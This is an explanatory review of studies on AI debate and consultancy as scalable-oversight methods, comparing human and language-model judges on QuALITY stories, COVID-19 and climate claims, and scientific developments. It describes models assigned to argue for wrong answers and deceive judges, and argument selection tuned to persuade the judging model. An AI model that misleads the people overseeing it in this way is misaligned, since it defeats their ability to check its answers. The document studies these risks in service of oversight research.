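# Human and Language Model Judges in Debate and Consultancy Studies

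## Debate, consultancy and the two kinds of judge

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do then chooses an answer. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Both methods belong to research on scalable oversight, which aims to keep human feedback accurate when the systems receiving it are more capable than the people giving it.

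The judge can be a person, usually not an expert on the question, or a language model, usually weaker or less informed than the models that argue. The research eventually aims to help people supervise AI models, but model judges cost less than human judges, so much of the evidence about debate now comes from models. A model judge serves as a stand-in when researchers treat its verdicts as evidence of what human judges would decide. Whether this is justified depends on how the two kinds of judge compare, which varies with the design of the experiments.

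### One question, from assignment to verdict

In an invented story about a space freighter, the ship's cook, Ilse, burns the navigator's charts the night before a landing. The question is why. Answer A, the correct one, is that she has learned the planet's air is deadly. Answer B is that a rival captain paid her to delay the ship. The experimenters assign A to one debater and B to the other and give both the whole story. They give the judge only the question and the two answers.

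Both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time. The debater for A quotes a line in which Ilse finds the medical log of an earlier crew, and the debater for B quotes one in which a stranger on the dock hands her an envelope. In the second round, they reply to each other. The debater for A quotes a later passage in which Ilse finds a letter from her sister in the envelope. The debater for B claims that the log concerned a different planet but offers no quotation. In the third round, the debater for A quotes the page of the log that names the planet. The judge reads the transcript and picks A. If the debater for A had overlooked the sister's letter, a careful judge might still have picked B, so a judge's accuracy also depends on the debaters' skill.

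In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant is assigned B in one run and quotes the line about the envelope. The judge asks what was inside, and the consultant replies that the story leaves this open. There is no opposing debater to point to the letter. In a separate run, the consultant argues for A. The judge cannot know in advance which of the two runs this is.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this form with three rounds in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They capped each debater's argument at 150 words and each consultant's at 300, so the judge had about the same amount to read in either format. They also ran an interactive debate, in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round.

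In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) use a consultant who lies half the time. They designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. In that method, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly, so if the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison. They use open consultancy instead, in which the model works out its own answer and argues for it.

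### What the judge lacks

An experiment on debate is informative about oversight only if the judge is at some disadvantage. Under information asymmetry, the arguing systems can read a text that the judge cannot, as in the freighter example. Under capability asymmetry, they are more able than the judge, regardless of what each can read. Hidden text was originally a substitute for greater capability. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), wanted to test it with agents more capable than the judge, but the systems of the time were mostly weaker than people. They therefore suggested giving the agents information that the judge cannot see.

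Hiding a text from the judges makes it easier to compare people with models, because both are left in nearly the same state of ignorance. A capability asymmetry between debater and judge does not put them on equal terms. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges and eight other models, with no hidden text. They point out that the capability gap between debater and judge was largest for the people and the open-source models and smallest for the proprietary ones. Some of the difference between human and model judges in such an experiment may therefore come from the size of the gap and not from the kind of judge.

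Hiding the text has its own drawback, because a debater can help the judge enormously just by finding the right passage. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from this. Their own judges see the whole programming or logic problem and the proposed answer, and the open question is whether a critic helps them check the answer.

Researchers measure the effect of debate against several reference points. The no-help baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the candidate answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it question-answering without the article. It doubles as a check on memory, because a model judge that does well on a hidden text with no help may have met that text in training. The full-text baseline is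 the accuracy of a judge who can read everything, and it marks roughly the best that debate could hope to reach. Khan and colleagues report how much of the distance between the two a protocol covers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy under the protocol} - \text{no-help accuracy}}{\text{full-text accuracy} - \text{no-help accuracy}}$$

In a hypothetical study where judges are 50% accurate with no help and 90% accurate with the full text, 80% accuracy with debate recovers three quarters of the gap. Studies that don't hide a text have no separate full-text baseline. Carro and colleagues also have no separate no-help group, and instead ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The benefit of debate can therefore mean a gain over consultancy, over the no-help baseline or over the judge's own earlier answer, and the same experiment can give quite different figures for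 each.

### QuALITY and the check on quotations

Much of the evidence from hidden texts rests on the questions in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 questions, each with four possible answers, on 381 English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers read the whole text first. To find out which questions required more than skimming, the team gave each one to five people who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and then five seconds to choose an answer. The 3,360 questions that most of these readers got wrong form the hard subset. On a sample of the full set, the majority vote of three new readers with unlimited time answered 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones correctly.

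Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used hard questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Both kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had named as the best distractor. Khan and colleagues did not measure how accurately people answered with the full text. They borrowed the 89% as a lower bound, since they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly.

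When debates are about fiction, a human judge lacks relevant knowledge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The team warned that the same stories are riskier for a model judge because the texts are public and probably appear in the training data of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used as a debater. A model judge might answer from memory of the story and ignore the debate.

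A judge who cannot read the story also cannot tell whether a debater has invented part of the plot, so Khan and colleagues had their debaters mark every quotation. A program strips the punctuation and capitals from the quotation and the story, looks for an exact match, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. In the freighter debate, the program would verify the line about the envelope because it appears in the story, but it cannot check whether the debater has described the line fairly. In debate, catching an unfair description is the opponent's job, but a consultant has no opponent.

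### Scoring a consultancy

Each debate contains both answers, so accuracy in debate is just the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct one. A consultancy contains the case for one answer only. Khan and colleagues therefore take the mean over the runs with the right answer assigned and the runs with the wrong one:

$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{\text{right}} + a_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

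Here $a_{\text{right}}$ is the share of correct verdicts when the consultant argues for the right answer, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share when the consultant argues for the wrong one, where a correct verdict means rejecting the consultant's answer. A judge who accepts whatever the consultant claims scores 100% in the first kind of run and 0% in the second, for a mean of 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Right-answer runs alone would make this judge look perfect. Using both kinds of run also keeps the odds even, as they are in debate.

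A model judge can judge the same question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer. A person who has heard the case for A can no longer judge the case for B independently, so in the human sessions Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random, then averaged the judges' accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones. Equal weighting keeps the result from depending on how many consultants happened to be honest. If judges are right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, the equally weighted average is 77.5%, but a raw average over a sample that was two-thirds honest would be 83%.

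### From human judges to model judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two agents with a human judge. The agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

They also saw that people would not have time to judge every debate, and proposed training a model on human verdicts to predict the rest. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than conducting one. To test it, they suggested showing the same debate to the model and to a person and measuring how closely their verdicts match. Most model judges in later studies are instead general-purpose models that researchers instruct to pick the correct answer,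 without training them on human verdicts. Such a judge could be very accurate and still predict human verdicts badly.

The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" already used a machine judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the classifier favored the honest agent's digit 88.9% of the time. The game involved no language, so it is very weak evidence about how people respond to arguments.

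The first experiments with people on QuALITY used debates of one or two turns and found no improvement in accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues did find an improvement, which they attributed to letting the debates run until the judge chose to stop, preventing the judge from reading any of the story, and allowing the judge to question the debaters.

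They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from the debating team and six members of the research team, who served as both debaters and judges. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, then decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. A judge who finishes at 80% on the correct answer after two extensions scores about −0.42, and one who stops at once on 50% scores −1. The penalty is there because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story. The team ran 413 sessions, with either people or GPT-4 doing the arguing.

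| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy of the human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

When humans argued, debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent although the same judges and stories recur. The team also developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, so the two protocols ran under slightly different conditions.

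With GPT-4 arguing, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 lied badly as a consultant. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The forced advocacy that Elasky and colleagues blame for weakening consultancy seems to have strengthened it when GPT-4 was the consultant. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancy, as with the sister's letter, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

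All the judges in that study were people. Khan and colleagues then had both people and models judge the same kind of debate. Kenton and colleagues used only models, explicitly as stand-ins for human judges, to cut costs and iterate faster. Their experiment took about five million model calls. Elasky and colleagues also used no human judges.

Using model judges saves a lot of annotator time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in over a thousand hours, or at least about nine minutes each. Because people remember what they read, nobody could judge two questions about the same story. This left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments, whereas a model can judge the same questions again under every new set-up. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model decisions but only 507 human ones. The human decisions came from five experiments with about 100 people in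 each. For a simple random sample of 100, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so groups of that size are too small to reveal a gap of a few points between people and models.

### What a comparison of judges can measure

Researchers can compare the two kinds of judge by how often each is right, how much each gains from debate, and whether they reach the same decisions on the same cases. These measures can give different results. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time without help and 88% after debate, while a person goes from 50% to 75%. The model is more accurate, but debate helps the person far more, and anyone who measured the benefit of debate on the model alone would conclude that it hardly works.

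Judges can be equally accurate without agreeing on individual cases. Two judges who each get 80% of two-answer questions right agree on every question if they get the same ones wrong, disagree on 32% if their mistakes are independent, and disagree on 40% if their mistakes never coincide. Researchers can measure accuracy and gain on separate groups of debates, but to measure agreement they have to show both kinds of judge the same transcripts. Irving and colleagues proposed this test for their predictor in 2018.

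## People and models judging the same reading-comprehension debates

Khan and colleagues ran the first large experiment in which both people and language models judged the same kind of debate. People were more accurate than models in every format. The experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and the debaters and the best model judge were both the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo. The results for model judges therefore describe systems several generations behind those of 2026. The results for people should stay relevant longer, although those people read arguments written by the same old model.

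### Preparing the debaters and the judges

GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, and the team used best-of-16 sampling to make its arguments more persuasive. In each round, the model drafted 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, read each draft next to a stock reply from the other side and estimated how likely it was to pick the debater's answer. The draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. This procedure selects only for persuasiveness, so it doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. The team selected consultants' arguments the same way.

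The prompts told debaters to open with some context for a reader who didn't know the story, to attack the opponent's case in the second round, and to answer the opponent's attack in the third. Debaters aimed for about 100 words per argument and consultants for about 200, well below their caps.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and got no feedback. The team then dropped everyone whose agreement with the other judges was in the bottom quarter and everyone whose written explanations it had rated as low quality, which left 21 people. It did not select judges by accuracy because it wanted a method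 that works when nobody has the correct answers. It later found that accuracy would have ranked the judges in much the same order.

The 21 judges then made 2,362 judgements in seven trial batches over five weeks. The main test came last, with 953 judgements on 47 questions over four weeks. Each judge saw a question only once, in one of four formats. Debate and consultancy each had an interactive version and a static one, in which the judge read a finished transcript. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge only read the result. The program generated a new transcript for every session, so two judges given the same question in the same format read different arguments.

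### Accuracy in each format

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | not measured | 92.5% |

The model column evidently describes GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model judge. The only figure for people with the full story is 89%, taken from the readers who tested QuALITY.

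Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. The trial batches gave similar results. With GPT-4 models as debaters, human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% even as the team changed the prompts, the word limits and how it selected arguments.

The model got 54% right in consultancy, barely better than a coin toss. It could clearly understand the stories, since it got 92.5% right when it read them in full, but it had trouble deciding how far to trust an advocate. It got 48% right with no help, which suggests that it wasn't remembering the stories from its training.

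The human figure of 60% with no help is harder to interpret. The only session of this kind that Khan and colleagues list used a separate batch of 24 questions, with 480 judgements. A few questions whose wording gave away the answer could explain the result. If everyone got five questions right and guessed on the other 19, accuracy would be about 60%. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to unaided human accuracy on the 47 test questions.

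The paper also labels its question sets inconsistently, which makes it unclear which questions the model figures rest on. The methods section calls the 47-question set $D_H$ and another set of 153 questions $T_H$, but the appendix uses $T_H$ for the 47. The appendix also describes a larger set of 400 questions, which only models judged, as about eight times the size of the set behind the main comparison of people and models. Only the 47-question set fits that ratio, so the main comparison must use the 47 questions that people judged.

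However, the model scores of 75.6% in debate and 92.5% with the full story may come from the larger set. The model judged each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped. If every score rests on two verdicts per question, 47 questions give 94 verdicts, and no whole number out of 94 rounds to either 75.6% or 92.5%. Out of 800 verdicts, 605 and 740 round to these percentages. People also beat the models on the shared 47 questions, but the size of their lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

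### Stronger and weaker model judges

Four models served as judges: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. All four read identical transcripts on the 400 questions. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate than weaker ones in debate, but hardly any more accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues show these accuracies in charts without printing the numbers, but every judge was more accurate in debate than in consultancy. An earlier version of their paper, which had no Mixtral judge, reached the same conclusion with the other three.

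A likely explanation is that a debate gives a good reader more evidence to compare. When two debaters quote conflicting passages, a strong model can work out which one answers the question. A dishonest consultant leaves out the conflicting passage, so the judge can't take it into account, however well it reads.

In one tournament match, GPT-3.5-Turbo debated the much stronger GPT-4-Turbo on 291 questions, with each model arguing for both answers. The weaker debater won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. A judge choosing at random would have picked it 50% of the time. These win rates measure how well a judge separates strong arguments from weak ones, not how often it picks the correct answer. But GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate judge when copies of one model debated each other.

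Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debates without a hidden text. Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions and did no better than when it answered the questions directly. The team suspected that the judge was too weak at weighing arguments. They didn't try human judges in that setting, so the human lead on QuALITY may not hold there.

They did check whether the debaters' skill matters to people as it does to models. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. To measure persuasiveness, the team used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

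$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

With model judges, the GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main test had a rating of 141. The team also had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60, on 32 new questions. Human accuracy was lower than in any batch with GPT-4 debaters, so weaker debaters made human judges less accurate too.

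The two weaker debaters gave nearly the same results, though. According to the debaters' ratings, Claude 2.1 should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 69% of debates, while GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 in only 59%. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that different things persuade people and models. The evidence is indirect, because each debater argued against a copy of itself and nobody measured how often people would pick Claude 2.1 over GPT-3.5-Turbo.

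### Questions from the judge and extra rounds

People were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. This surprised the team, because judges in interactive debate can ask questions to steer it towards whatever is still unclear. One possible reason is that the opposing debater already raises most of the objections a judge would think of.

All four model judges were less accurate in interactive debate than in static debate on the 400 questions. These results are not fully comparable with the human results, however, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in all of the interactive debates and the other three models only judged the finished transcripts. Those three models were less accurate because they read debates that GPT-4-Turbo had interrupted. No people judged the same transcripts, so it's possible that GPT-4-Turbo's questions made the debates worse and would have lowered human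 judges' accuracy too.

Khan and colleagues had the impression that people asked more pointed questions than the model did. In one consultancy about why a boss was angry with an employee, the consultant defended the wrong answer, that a senator had reprimanded the boss. When the human judge objected that the consultant hadn't shown that a senator was involved, the consultant repeated a quotation about a senator's secretary. The judge then asked whether the reprimand was in the story or the consultant had inferred it, and the consultant admitted that the text described no such confrontation. The judge rejected its answer with 85% confidence.

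When the team extended debates to six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, slightly fewer than the three used in the main comparison. The team chose three so that debaters could both attack and defend, and a human judge could step in twice.

Khan and colleagues suggest that extra rounds didn't help because the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate the draft arguments, the probability it gave to the wrong debater's answer fell from round to round. The suggestion may still be right for weak judges, who could be losing track of a longer argument.

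In consultancy, extra rounds made the model judges more accurate. Consultants became less convincing under continued questioning, whichever answer they defended. The team thinks the questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

There is no matching experiment with people because all the human debates had three rounds. In a survey that 16 of the 21 judges answered, none said that they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. These are only opinions, but they suggest that people still found the later rounds helpful.

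### Where the human verdicts went wrong

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times in the main test, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each mistake, the team read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, then recorded what had gone wrong. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the rarer causes.

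| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| The judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| The judge misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The side with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The debater with the correct answer didn't respond properly to the opponent | – | 26% |
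| The correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| The correct answer required a large inference from the text | 4% | 14% |

The main problem in consultancy was missing evidence, as it had been when Michael and colleagues used human consultants. One question asked why nobody in a small town had heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that Gorka was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant argued that he was using a false name. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, and later whether there was any evidence of a false name. Each time, the consultant quoted more townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about centuries of travel between the stars. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

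In debate, the evidence was usually available, but the debater with the correct answer failed to use it. In one story, two aliens in disguise meet in Tangier and tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The question was what Paul was doing there. Each debater quoted one of the two speeches and claimed it was Paul's. The quotation check verified both because both are in the story, but it couldn't show who was speaking. The narrator's question to Paul, which comes directly before Paul's reply, would have shown which speech was his. The debater with the correct answer never quoted it and repeated the same line in all three rounds, and the judge picked the wrong answer.

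Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters are the limiting factor in human accuracy in debate. But judges' inattention contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts. The sample of wrong verdicts is small. If people judged as many debates as consultancies, as the design intended, only about 57 debate verdicts were wrong.

The team didn't do a similar analysis for the model judges. It describes some of their general weaknesses, such as a preference for longer arguments, but doesn't count how many wrong verdicts each one caused. The same debater model argued before both kinds of judge, so poor quotations presumably misled the models too. But in debate, the model judge was wrong about twice as often as people were, and many of the additional mistakes probably came from how it read the arguments. Researchers could test this by sorting the mistakes GPT-4-Turbo made on debates that people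 judged correctly, which would show what it missed. The team already ran the model on the transcripts that people had judged, to study its confidence.

### Advantages on each side

The human judges had passed a selection that removed nearly a third of the recruits. Before the main test, they had each judged about 160 cases on average, including 24 with the correct answers. The models had only a prompt, which the team had improved over several versions. People recruited without selection or practice might well have scored lower than 88%.

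Seeing example debates also helped the best model, GPT-4-Turbo. When Khan and colleagues put two to four debates with their correct answers into the prompt, its accuracy rose by about six percentage points, half the gap between it and the human judges in debate. More examples brought no further gain, and GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't benefit at all. The team also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to give the correct answer made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate.

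The small number of questions matters most for the debate comparison. With one verdict on each of 47 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is as large as the human lead. The lead itself is somewhat less uncertain, because unusually hard questions would lower both human and model scores. In consultancy, the human lead is 24 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The 400-question set gives more reliable figures for the models, but no person judged it.

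Best-of-16 sampling is a less obvious source of unfairness, because GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and was the strongest model judge. A dishonest consultant therefore used the draft most likely to convince that judge, while nobody had tuned the arguments to people. This probably lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in consultancy. It seems to have raised its accuracy in debate, since GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when the team used a different model to select the arguments. Fleming later repeated the experiment on a small scale without optimising the debaters this way and found that debate could still be effective, so the benefit of debate doesn't seem to depend entirely on this procedure.

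In static consultancy, people had to rely on the questions GPT-4-Turbo had asked, and if those questions were poor, consultancy would look worse than it is. Interactive consultancy avoids this problem because people asked their own questions, and the team found no significant difference between the two versions. People still did better with debate than with interactive consultancy, although the evidence for that (p = 0.048) is much weaker than in the static comparison.

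## Judges who already hold a belief about the question

People who judged debates about obscure science-fiction stories mostly started out guessing, because hardly anyone has an opinion about the plot of such a story. People already have opinions about topics like vaccines or nuclear fusion, and language models start with whatever they learned in training. A judge's accuracy after a debate on these topics depends partly on prior knowledge, and people and models usually have different amounts of it.

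The starting point also affects whether debate seems to help. Suppose that reading a debate makes a judge abandon a right answer with probability $q$ and correct a wrong one with probability $r$. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy before the debate, accuracy afterwards is

$$a_{\text{after}} = a(1 - q) + (1 - a)\,r$$

With $q$ at 10% and $r$ at 50%, a judge who starts at 40% accuracy rises to 66%, but a judge who starts at 90% falls to 86%. Both respond to arguments in the same way, but the second judge loses more right answers than it gains because it starts with so few wrong ones to correct.

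Two studies had both people and models judge debates on questions of this kind. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that models judged as well as people, and better when told to answer as particular people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but did little for most models and made some worse.

### People with opinions about COVID-19

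Rahman and colleagues used 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19 from a dataset that experts had fact-checked against journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A person's general views about the pandemic don't determine whether they judge this claim correctly, since someone who trusts masks could easily get it wrong and someone who distrusts them could get it right.

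The team surveyed 650 paid participants recruited through Prolific and kept 68. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines didn't work. Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then judged the claim again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite web articles, some accurate and some containing misinformation. The judges couldn't read the articles, but they could ask questions after each round.

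The table gives percentages of sessions. The last two columns follow from the accuracies and from how often judges changed their answer.

| Protocol | Judges' views | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
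| Consultancy | Mainstream | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Across all 448 sessions of each protocol, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Debate's advantage came entirely from judges keeping more of their right answers. They switched from right to wrong in 9.6% of debates and 19.0% of consultancies. They switched from wrong to right no more often in debate (16.5%) than in consultancy (17.6%).

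People who began with the right answer were more likely to abandon it after consultancy than after debate, whether their initial confidence was low or high. Among those with low confidence, 41% abandoned it after consultancy and 12% after debate. Among those with high confidence, the figures were 27% and 13%. At any level of confidence, the two protocols didn't differ significantly in how often judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

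Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points, p < 0.01) than for sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2). But debate raised both groups by about seven points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptics slightly better. By the paper's counts, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with a wrong consultant in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. Perhaps people who distrust health authorities are also slower to trust a lone adviser. The difference could also be chance, since the test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two protocols gave p = 0.13.

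When the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60% of sessions. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right, and gave up a correct answer 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. These results are evidence against the team's suggestion that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

The comparison unfairly favoured debate, because all 68 people did the consultancies first and the team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy beforehand was only two points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy therefore probably overstates the effect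 of the protocol. The rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debates is more reliable evidence of that effect, because it was measured on the same people before and after.

The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. It reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

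### Models that answer as those people

Rahman and colleagues then had models judge the same COVID-19 claims. After debate, GPT-4o with ordinary instructions was right 69.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, was right 70.7% of the time. Both did about as well as the human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time.

The team also tried persona-conditioned judges. They gave GPT-4o a human participant's age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, along with that person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. These judges reached 77.3% accuracy when the debaters knew nothing about the persona and 78.5% when the debaters could tailor their arguments to it. Both figures are significantly higher than the human judges' accuracy. Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, by as much as 19 points with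 Qwen.

The persona-conditioned judges were eight points more accurate than the people they imitated, which is surprising because a faithful imitation would also reproduce those people's mistakes. The instructions may explain the difference, since they gave these judges stricter rules about evidence than the ordinary judges had. The persona-conditioned judges were told to count evidence as verified only if the debater had highlighted it and given a web address, and to challenge claims without a proper citation. Those rules could have raised accuracy even without the persona. Separating the two effects would require testing each without the other.

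The results also don't show how much these judges learned from the debates, because the comparison gives only their final accuracy. Without the debates, GPT-4o might have been right 60% of the time, or 75%. It was also judging copies of itself, so the debaters' only advantage was the articles they could cite.

In a separate test, GPT-4o and Qwen judged 184 claims about climate change. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the accuracy of both models, while debate gave steadier results. Rahman and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, and remark that after a debate Qwen "sometimes even improves" on its unaided answers, which implies that it often didn't. Raw accuracy is a poor measure here because almost 80% of the claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored nearly 80%.

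### Ten developments that people doubt

Carro and colleagues recorded how accurate the models were before the debate. They used ten little-known developments, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements that fit the general ones. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

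In the three rounds of debate, each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had to argue from the general statement that fit its side. The debater for the false answer about supersonic flight therefore had to claim that no supersonic aircraft worked, while its opponent talked about Concorde.

The human judges, also from Prolific, first said which general statement they believed, then picked one of the specific statements, read the debate and picked again. Each person judged only one case, so they couldn't carry over what they learned from one debate to another. The main debate result comes from 92 of the 507 participants.

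| What people did | General belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | True | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| | False | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Questioned a consultant, then answered the same question | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
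| | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, after correcting for multiple tests). Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Most of the gain came from people with the false general belief, although more than half of them still chose the wrong statement at the end. In consultancy, 16 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

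The debate group started unusually low, ten points less accurate than the consultancy group before either had read anything, which can only be due to chance or a difference in who took part. The groups' final accuracies differ by nine points, well within the margin of error for groups this small. Their changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. This is some evidence that people gained more from debate than from consultancy, but it's weaker than the contrast between a significant result and a null one suggests.

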